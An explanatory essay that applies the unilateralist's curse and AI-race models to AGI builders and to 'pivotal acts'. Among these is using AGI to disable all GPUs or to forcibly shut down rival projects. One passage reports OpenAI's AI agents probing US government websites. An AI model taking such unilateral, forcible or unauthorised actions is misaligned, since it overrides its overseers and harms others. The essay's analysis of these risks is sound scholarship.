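# Does the unilateralist's curse count against pivotal acts or against reckless AGI builders?

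## What is the unilateralist's curse, and what is a pivotal act?

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone in a way that affects everybody. The group then takes harmful steps too often, because the actor who judges a step most favourably decides for the rest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem and models it mathematically, with examples from biology, nuclear secrets and climate engineering.

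People who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn opposite lessons from the unilateralist's curse. A number of companies and states ("builders") are developing or could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some who think AGI could kill everyone say the curse already operates among the builders, since one builder that underrates the danger is enough to bring disaster on all. They look to a pivotal act, a single large action by one actor that ends the danger of others building unsafe AGI. Critics answer that the curse applies to pivotal acts too, because whoever attempts one is the actor that judged its own plan most favourably, and so perhaps the one most mistaken about it.

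### The model

Bostrom and colleagues open with an invented case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. In a second invented case, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all of them. The paper also gives real cases, including the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the nineteenth century could have done this, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, importing a dozen or two from England because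 he believed a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The model simplifies such cases to N actors, each considering the same step. The step's true value, V*, is how good or bad it would be for everyone. No actor knows V*, so each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d. All of them want only the common good, so each acts if its estimate is above zero and holds back if it is below. The step happens if any one of them acts.

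Now take a harmful step, for which V* is negative. An actor goes wrong if its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V*. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so that F(x) is the chance that an error comes out at x or lower. A single actor then holds back with probability F(−V*) and acts with probability 1 − F(−V*). The group avoids the mistake only if all N actors hold back. Because their errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

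P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In their worked example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so V* = −1 describes a step whose harm is as large as the typical error people make in judging it. F(1) is 0.841, so one actor alone would take this step by mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50% at four actors, but the formula gives 49.9% there, so strictly it takes five.

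The same formula covers milder and graver harms:

| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 49.9% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

When there are about ten or more actors, someone almost always takes a step that is only slightly bad. In a small group, someone seldom takes a very bad step, but the chance grows with the number of actors. At V* = −2, it rises from about one in forty for a lone actor to more than one in three for twenty. The expected loss is the chance that someone acts multiplied by the size of the harm. For five actors, it is greatest when V* is close to −1, at about 0.58. Milder steps happen more often but do less harm, while at V* = −2 the expected loss falls to 0.22 because so few actors misjudge a step that bad.

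As N grows, P approaches 1. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove this in an endnote to *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, the earlier working-paper version of the article, and give the one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the step's harm exceeds that limit, nobody can make a big enough mistake to take the step, so F(−V*) equals 1 and P stays at zero however many actors there are. A normal distribution has no such limit, so a blunder becomes likely in a large enough group.

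When a step is good, it helps that any one actor can take it alone. If V* = +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but five actors all wrongly hold back only about once in ten thousand cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this "flipside" among states: if one state solves the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue what people intend) and shares the solution, others are likely to adopt it. The formula gives the odds that a group will take a harmful step, but it takes V* as given, so it can't show whether any particular step is harmful.

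### The winner's curse

Bostrom and colleagues took the structure of their problem from auction theory. Suppose several companies bid for a plot of land with an unknown amount of oil under it. The oil is worth about the same to each of them, but their geologists disagree about how much there is. The company with the highest estimate bids the most and wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, and the winner overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse. It grows with the number of bidders. When errors are normal and independent, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above it. Here, "selection effect" means the same overestimate in an actor who takes a step alone. It can arise even if nobody is careless, because the process selects whoever overestimated the most.

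The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an explanation in 2005 for why bidders do not allow for this. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) applies their explanation to auction design. Their bidders correctly predict how often others will bid high or low, but miss the link between a rival's bid and the rival's information. They therefore don't realize that if everybody else bids low, everybody else has probably seen discouraging evidence. A parameter, χ, measures how strongly a bidder makes this mistake. At χ = 0 the bidder is fully rational, and above zero the winner's curse becomes possible.

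The winner's curse closely parallels the problem of acting alone. When several others could have taken a step and have not, their inaction is some evidence about their estimates, and the naive actor in Bostrom and colleagues' model ignores it. But a bidder wants the purchase to be worthwhile for itself, while the unilateralist wants the step to be worthwhile for everyone. As a result, the winning bidder bears the loss from its own overestimate, while the loss from the unilateralist's overestimate falls on all the actors who judged correctly and on everyone who had no say.

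### Neither selfishness nor bias

In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, every actor is public-spirited, not reckless or greedy. Each is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it, so no individual leans towards action or against it, and the bias appears only in the group as a whole.

The endnotes of the 2013 working paper distinguish the curse from other causes of harmful action. Optimism about one's own projects makes harmful steps more likely, but it would do so even with a single actor, so this effect is separate from the curse. Pessimism may offset the curse when there are few actors, but the chance of a mistake still rises with their number as long as a large enough overestimate remains possible. A self-interested actor may also cause harm because what is good for it is bad for everyone else, or because it overestimates its own gain. Since optimism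 and self-interest can produce the same bad outcome as the curse, blaming the curse requires some reason to think that honest disagreement caused the harm.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that if the members of a group are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, their pooled judgement becomes more reliable as the group grows. The unilateralist's curse also depends on independent errors, but the highest estimate decides the outcome instead of the average one. Adding members pushes the highest estimate further above V*, even as it brings the average closer, so the curse gets worse as the group grows.

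Bostrom and colleagues chose examples that are hard to undo, where they think the problem is more severe. It still exists for reversible actions, because someone has to spend resources reversing the mistake, the damage may come before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may waste resources repeatedly undoing each other's actions.

The curse has an opposite, the spoiler case, in which a good step needs everyone's cooperation and any one actor can block it. For example, a single permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. The group acts only if its most pessimistic member agrees, so it takes good steps too seldom.

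Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity for both forms of the curse. Under this principle, actors become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the curse.

### What the model assumes

The formula is only as good as its fit to a case, and four assumptions carry most of the weight.

- Every actor aims at the common good. Bostrom and colleagues leave open what exactly that consists of. It depends at least partly on the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, and it may include how that wellbeing is distributed. But all the actors must be estimating the same quantity. Two actors who agree about every consequence of a step and disagree about whether those consequences are good do not fit easily into a model with one V*.
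- The errors are independent. This is what allows the formula to raise F(−V*) to the power N. At the opposite extreme, if five actors all relied on the same faulty report and made the same error, they would act or hold back together, and at V* = −1 the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to the lone actor's 16%. The 2013 working paper concedes that real actors are likely to have information that is not independent.
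- The value of the step does not depend on who takes it. A leaked document is the same document whoever leaks it, so some cases meet this condition almost exactly. Others are doubtful, since a careful actor and a careless one may carry out the same plan with quite different results.
- One actor is enough. Each must be able to complete the step whatever the others do. If it takes two actors, or if the others can stop a step that has begun, the single highest estimate no longer settles the outcome.

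The percentages above also assume that each actor acts whenever its own estimate of the action's value is above zero, without correcting for the curse. An actor that understood its situation would require a higher estimate before acting, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher under a further set of assumptions.

### Pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. It is defined in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with AI alignment as one of its main subjects. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses the term for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". It is a "guarded" term, which means that the definition is deliberately strict because people will be tempted to stretch it. In the entry's example of stretching, a researcher with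 money for AI safety writes a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles, then defends its importance by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. Even if each step is true, the paper is not a pivotal act, because it is one small influence among thousands and a pivotal act has to change the whole situation by itself.

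A card game makes the standard clearer. Someone deals from a deck of mostly ordinary cards and a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace a catastrophe, and the dealing goes on until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One that raised the share of red aces from 50% to 51% would be very desirable but not pivotal, since the game would go on much as before. A joker that prevented any ace from ever being drawn would be momentous, but the entry adds that it would not necessarily be good.

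Arbital's list of candidate pivotal acts includes making some people significantly more intelligent than anyone alive today, and building a limited AGI that could prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not qualify, because neither would resolve the alignment problem. A unified world government with a strong system for monitoring dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

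Researchers at first used "pivotal" for catastrophes as well as rescues, but since late 2021 they have reserved it for good events. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the term's spread, says that its author first heard the term discussed in 2020, and then much more often after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The author suspects that most people picked up the meaning from context and never read the definition.

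The meaning they picked up is narrower than the one in Arbital's entry. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, describes a pivotal act as some large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". He argues that a leading builder cannot make the world safe just by being careful. Computing hardware is everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. If the powerful actors all refrained, he says, that would only delay the outcome. Building a weak, harmless AI would not help either, because it would not stop the next builder. He concludes that while few actors have AGI, they must use it to stop the rest. He asserts the two-year figure without deriving it.

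His stock example is disabling all the world's GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems, though he says he does not advocate this. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power an AI would need to prevent anyone else from destroying the world. He also uses it to test alignment proposals: if a method could not be used on a system capable of something that large, he thinks it does not address the problem. He admits that the choice is partly tactical, because all the pivotal acts he knows of are outside what is politically acceptable to discuss, and an example he can disown lets the discussion continue.

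Others have taken the idea more literally. The AI researcher Andrew Critch reported in 2022 that he had heard dozens of people argue for forcibly shutting down rival projects, and that at least a dozen of them stood by the argument when he pressed them. His account is informal, and he adds that the leading companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to share the view. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) attacks the version in which one AGI development team shuts down all the others by force. Critch uses "force" to mean violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. A sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, contrasts the single act with a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions achieve the same change of course.

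Critch's version connects the two ideas because it describes a step that one actor could take for the supposed good of everyone and against the wishes of the others. Yudkowsky's definition is harder to compare with the model. By that definition, a pivotal act makes a large positive difference, so its true value, V*, is above zero, and the curse does no harm where V* is positive. But a builder deciding whether to go ahead has only a plan and an estimate of how it will turn out. If the estimate is wrong, the builder carries out a failed attempt, possibly a catastrophic one, so the curse applies to attempts at pivotal acts.

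## Does the curse explain why companies build AI that they call dangerous?

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a harmful step happens because one actor wrongly believes that it is good. The heads of the leading AI companies don't obviously fit that description, because several of them have said publicly that AI might destroy civilisation. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes four of them from 2023. In January, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". In February, Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, counted AI among the biggest risks to the future of civilisation. In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that people must take the risks as seriously as climate change, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human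 civilization" at between 10% and 25%. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Amodei was no less worried by January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people acted quickly and wisely.

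A builder can admit that AI is dangerous and still think that building it is a good idea, however. Suppose it estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of L and a success as a gain of G. Its estimate of the value of building is then 0.75G − 0.25L, which is above zero whenever G is more than a third of L. So a builder that says alarming things about AI can still be the optimist in the model, if it rates the benefits highly enough.

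The curse is one possible explanation of why such builders go ahead. Another is a race, in which each builder keeps the gains from winning while everybody shares the harm, so building can be worthwhile for each of them even if they all agree it is bad for the world. A builder may also think that it is safer than its rivals and that the world is better off if it gets there first. These explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies, because better judgement would remove the curse but do little about a race.

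### Where mistakes go uncaught

The case for taking the curse seriously in AI is ten years old. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument of Bostrom and colleagues but doubts that it matters much in ordinary life, because societies have built institutions that catch individual mistakes. He imagines a researcher whose computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule with possible side effects. Many competitors are running similar searches, so the curse might seem to be a reason for the researcher to hold back. Armstrong says that the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects. Similarly, most ideas that the majority thinks worthless are worthless, but a market economy needs entrepreneurs to try them anyway.

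Armstrong thinks the curse matters where no such protection exists, as with tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), under-regulated fields and new technologies. One tail risk came from researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They defended their work with internal reviews and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge, but nobody had designed those tools for a risk of that size. Because there is little data on rare disasters, people also have to rely on models, and their estimates vary more. For under-regulated fields, his example is the lead that companies added to petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to detect or control pollution. Governments also seldom regulate new technologies in advance, and he adds that a very large technology company can release a product to so many people at once that governments may be unable to undo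 it.

He says future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, is all of these at once. Amodei describes the lack of protection in much the same way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He contrasts them with AI models, which have gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

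Armstrong's argument explains why a mistaken builder would do more damage than a mistaken drug researcher. It gives no evidence that builders are mistaken, or that they build because of a mistake.

### Is the most optimistic builder deciding for everyone?

The model assumes that one actor is enough to bring about the outcome. That fits AGI well if the worst fears are right, because a single unsafe AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever the other builders did. But in the standard picture of the curse, an outlier acts while most of the group holds back. The AI industry looks different, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all building.

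If five builders independently judged a step with V* = −1, the chance that three or more would go ahead is about 3%, and the chance that all five would is about one in ten thousand. So five active builders are hard to explain by independent, honest mistakes about a clearly harmful step. Either building is less harmful than that, or the builders share their mistakes, or something other than honest misjudgment drives them.

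Five may be too few to count as the number of possible builders, because it includes only companies whose founders went ahead. Other people with the money and skill may have judged building too dangerous. If fifty groups could have started to build, and each judged the step independently at V* = −1, about eight would be expected to build by mistake. At V* = −2, the expected number is only about one. A crowded industry is therefore consistent with the curse if building is moderately harmful and the pool of possible builders is large, but the curse is a less likely explanation if building is a very bad idea.

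The assumption of independent errors also looks weak. The companies train similar systems, read each other's papers and hire from the same small group of researchers, so if they are wrong about the danger, they are probably wrong for some of the same reasons. Agreement among builders is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

Self-deception could produce shared errors without any selection. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of scientists who harmed themselves with their own work. Isaac Newton suffered mercury poisoning after decades of alchemy, and Thomas Midgley Jr. gave himself lead poisoning with the same lead he insisted was safe. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who regard disaster as close to certain, don't think self-deception accounts for the AI companies. Unlike Midgley,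 Altman and Amodei have said that their products might not be safe.

### Private gain and shared harm

A person can care about the survival of humanity and still choose to put it at risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* lists three conditions under which this can be rational for the individual. The harm must be only possible, or far in the future, so that it doesn't cancel the benefits; the person must not value humanity's survival enormously more than everything else they want; and the AI must benefit them materially. Taking the risk can then be rational because most of the loss from extinction falls on other people. Amodei himself has pointed to the money, calling the trillions of dollars at stake the "trap" in his January essay, as Quartz reported.

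The unilateralist's curse assumes that every actor aims at the common good. That assumption fails here, and competition makes matters worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this happens. Armstrong and Bostrom have also written about the curse, but no one in this model misjudges the danger.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

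Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. All of them choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

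s = μ / (e × n)

If μ/(en) is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). The table gives this chance for μ = 1, which means the gap between the most and least capable teams can be as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity e = 1 | Enmity e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Like the curse, this danger grows with the number of actors, at least when teams don't know their own capabilities. But every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, so perfect judgement would not prevent a disaster that comes from what the teams want.

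In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, with two teams at e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability, and it stays at 67% if every team's capability is public. Bostrom and colleagues found that actors can reduce the curse by sharing their estimates of an action's value. Sharing views about the danger therefore helps if the builders are honestly mistaken, but publishing who is close to winning may make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues prefer to reduce enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams.

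The model is very simple. It has one winner, one moment of launch and a fixed penalty for being careful, whereas real teams can observe each other and change course. It still shows that a group of well-informed builders can reach a result that none of them would choose.

A newer model asks whether a bigger disaster would frighten builders into slowing down. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper whose current draft dates from May 2026, concludes that it would not. Tan has two players. The one that deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader wins a prize V, and otherwise both players lose D, the cost of a catastrophe. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

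Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. The player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He uses "suicide region" for the range in which a player deploys even though its own expected payoff is negative. The following figures come from setting I = 10 and π = 0.7 in his equations.

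| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Prize at which a player in the race deploys | Prize at which deploying has a positive expected payoff for that player | Prize at which it has a positive expected payoff for both players together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.3 | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 35.7 | 57.1 |

With D at 50, a player would deploy for a prize of 20 even though it expects to lose by deploying, because it expects to lose more if it doesn't.

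This argument depends on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, the rival deploys an equally dangerous AGI, so waiting gives no protection. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the follower's payoff would be zero and D would matter again. Tan himself contrasts this with nuclear war, where a country that doesn't strike first can preserve the peace, so a larger catastrophe makes attacking less attractive. He also cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his applies once it is under way. Whether AI companies can still affect each other's decisions to build is then an empirical question that a model can't settle by assumption.

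### When each builder thinks it is the safest

Tan calls the remaining explanation benevolent preemption. A builder that believes its rivals are careless may see winning as a duty. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. He also cites Musk's presentation of xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, and Altman's claim that an American-led, democratic AGI is the only protection against authoritarian ones. The same reasoning applies between states. Willison recounts that Amodei warned in July 2026 about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States.

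To put this into the model, Tan gives the player two different chances of a safe outcome. It believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and the rival's with probability π_rival. The payoff from leading is now π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I, and the payoff from following is −(1 − π_rival)D. Subtract the second expression from the first, and the result is:

Gain from leading = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

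The catastrophe no longer cancels. The last term, D(π_self − π_rival), is what Tan calls the "saviour premium", the value that a player places on preventing its less careful rival from going first. Setting the gain to zero gives the smallest prize for which the player will deploy:

V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

With I = 10 and both players at 0.7, the prize must be at least 14.3, as before. If a player believes that its rival's chance is only 0.5, the premium at D = 20 is 4, and the required prize falls to 8.6. At D = 50 the premium is 10, which covers the cost, so the player would deploy for no prize. Above D = 50, it would deploy even if success were worth less than nothing to it. So when a player believes its rival's chance is lower than its own, the more it fears a catastrophe, the smaller the prize it needs to deploy.

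This could help to explain how the same people can warn about AI and build it. Tan also says that the equation formalises the unilateralist's curse, but it lacks the curse's essential parts. The players don't estimate a true value with random error, because the modeller chooses both probabilities, and no process selects the highest of a group of estimates. A player with π_self = 0.7 and π_rival = 0.5 behaves the same way whether those beliefs are right or wrong.

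The two models also differ on grave harms. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the more harmful an action is, the less likely anyone is to take it. In Tan's model, a player that trusts itself becomes more eager to act as the potential catastrophe gets worse. An AI builder that speeds up as it grows more afraid fits Tan's model.

The curse could be added to Tan's model. Suppose that five builders are equally safe, each with a true chance of 0.6, and that each judges its rivals correctly but estimates its own chance with a typical error of 0.1. With five estimates, the selection effect is 1.16 standard errors, so the most confident builder would put its own chance at about 0.72. With I = 10 and D = 50, that builder would deploy for a prize of about 6, while a builder with an accurate estimate would wait for a prize of 16.7. The selection effect and the saviour premium work together here,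 and the builder that most overrates its own safety is the most likely to go first. In this version, unlike Tan's, the confidence is an error, and comparing estimates with the other four builders would reveal it.

Some builders may really be safer than others, in which case their confidence is justified. If the probabilities are right, a world in which the careful player wins has a 30% chance of catastrophe instead of 50%. Tan notes that players who invest different amounts in safety research would differ in this way, but he leaves that case to other work. In his model, however, the chance of a safe AGI is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the speed of learning. A careful player that would reach 0.7 but hurries, deploying after 42% less research time, ends up at 0.5 and can therefore lose its whole advantage over its rival.

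### Would the companies slow down together?

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* claimed that everyone might privately agree that rushing to AGI is madness while nobody wants to be the one who slows down. In a May 2025 comment on it, Matthew Barnett, who has written about the risks of AI and cofounded an AI startup, disputed that the AI companies are in a race at all. He argued that if they were trapped in one, they should want a way for everybody to slow down at once.

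Barnett replied that AI is unlike pollution, where a factory can dump the harm on others. If an unsafe AI kills everyone, it also kills the engineers and investors who built it and makes their billions of dollars of shares worthless. He takes the main benefits to be higher incomes and faster medical progress, which are also widely shared, so he concludes that each company's private calculation is already close to society's. He thinks some companies go faster than others would like because they disagree about how large the risk is and how much growth is worth. He compares this with a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster growth against a chance of extinction and can reach very different answers depending on the values assumed for each.

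Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argues instead that much of what companies and states want from AGI cannot be shared, because it is power over others or safety from the power of others. He says that fear of what Google's leaders would do with AGI was a large part of why Musk helped to found OpenAI. Companies also have an ordinary business incentive to keep up. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on each sale while its competitors earn margins of 50%, which can bankrupt it.

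Shulman also described how small increases in risk add up. A builder that expects a rival to take a given risk with the world counts only the risk it adds. If the rival's AGI would have a 20% chance of ending in disaster, a builder may weigh the gains from winning against a rise from 20% to 22%, and the next builder then starts from 22%. Each can regard its own contribution as minor, even if none of them would have accepted the total at the beginning. The post's author answered Barnett with a similar case. Two people share a button that has a 10% chance of killing them both and pays whoever presses it a million dollars if they survive. The danger rises with every press. They agree on all the facts, but each has a reason to press first if the other might.

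In Tan's terms, Barnett and Shulman disagree about the loser's share of the prize, which Tan calls S. The race is worst when S is zero. It ends when the prize is split equally, because then no prize is large enough to make a player deploy just to be first. At some share in between, the two racing players would wait as long as they would jointly want. With I = 10 and π = 0.7, that share is 27% at D = 20 and 37.5% at D = 50. Barnett's case requires that the losing companies and countries get a large part of the benefits of AGI. Neither he nor Shulman estimates how much the losers would get.

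Barnett did propose a test. If companies would prefer joint restraint but feel forced to race, they should be lobbying for measures that slow everyone down while going as fast as they can themselves. As far as he knew in May 2025, they weren't lobbying for such measures, and he took this as a sign that they didn't want to go much slower. He had a point given the evidence at the time, but events in 2026 have changed that evidence.

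On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote soon afterwards, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

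The statement comes close to meeting Barnett's test, though it asks for less than a slowdown. Its signers say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they want help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They could sign without giving anything up, and the request doesn't oblige their employers to stop. Still, someone who thought that the fastest possible progress was good for the world would have little reason to ask for a way to slow it down.

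Amodei made a more definite proposal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (ANI, 2026) lists its three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and left the other two steps for everyone to take together. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

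A builder in a race would be expected to behave this way, giving up alone what it can without falling behind and asking for the rest to be mutual. Anthropic had already shown the same pattern in February. It had once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under Anthropic's new policy the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This counts against the idea that voluntary promises can hold a race back. It is also hard to reconcile with Barnett's view that each company simply chooses the balance of risk and reward it likes best, because a rival's position would then not matter to the decision.

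Some decisions by AI companies do not fit the race models. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, will not slow a race unless it changes the payoffs, and that it may even speed one up among players that each think themselves the safest. But in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models on its own. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, tied the pause to incidents in which the company's AI agents had probed US government websites, and reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards. A pause of unknown length by one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that the builders are freer to stop than in Tan's model, where waiting achieves nothing.

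The curse may still explain part of the industry's behaviour. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security worries, as ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Shulman had predicted a year earlier that the least concerned players would raise the level of risk without any pressure from others, and that the rest would then compete against that higher level. On this account, the curse explains why the builder with the most favourable estimate sets the pace, and the race explains why more worried builders try to keep up. Barnett also accepted during the exchange that the people pushing hardest for faster progress are probably those least worried about it, and that this could produce a unilateralist's curse. He added that the most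 worried people could have the opposite effect if they could hold up progress for everybody, which is the spoiler case.

### Is building a net harm?

The curse does harm only when V* is below zero. Barnett's main objection to using it against the AI companies is that nobody has shown that V* is below zero for AGI. He sees the dispute as a normal disagreement about facts and values.

Bostrom, who helped develop the theory of the curse, has since argued that building superintelligence could be worth a great deal of risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die soon, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

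His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. At the 25% at the top of Amodei's range, the expected remaining life would be 1,050 years. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to 33%, which is still above Amodei's figure. On Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate, under which catastrophe is almost certain, building would be a mistake even by the more generous calculation.

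The choice of whom to count matters at least as much as any of these numbers. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Counting the people who might have lived later makes the loss from extinction far larger. He acknowledges that his 2003 paper found that, with future generations included, even very long delays could be right if they reduced the risk of existential catastrophe.

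Two builders could therefore agree that the chance of disaster is 20% and still disagree about the sign of V*, because one counts future people and the other doesn't. The model assumes a single V*, so it doesn't cover that kind of disagreement. The curse can explain why the builders go ahead only to the extent that they and their critics disagree about facts, such as how likely an AGI is to escape human control, rather than about values.

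Much also depends on whether the question is why companies want AGI or why they don't delay it for safety work. Barnett and Shulman argue mostly about the first, and on that they are not far apart. Shulman puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more and does not want a permanent ban. But he believes that most company leaders who expect to build AGI would spend a year or two on safety work first if they had no competitors.

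Bostrom's calculations support both halves of that position. When he allows safety to improve with time, the best policy is often to wait, because a delay lowers the risk of launching while exposing people to only a few more years of ordinary mortality. The best delay is less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting gains little. He recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that badly managed pauses could do more harm than good.

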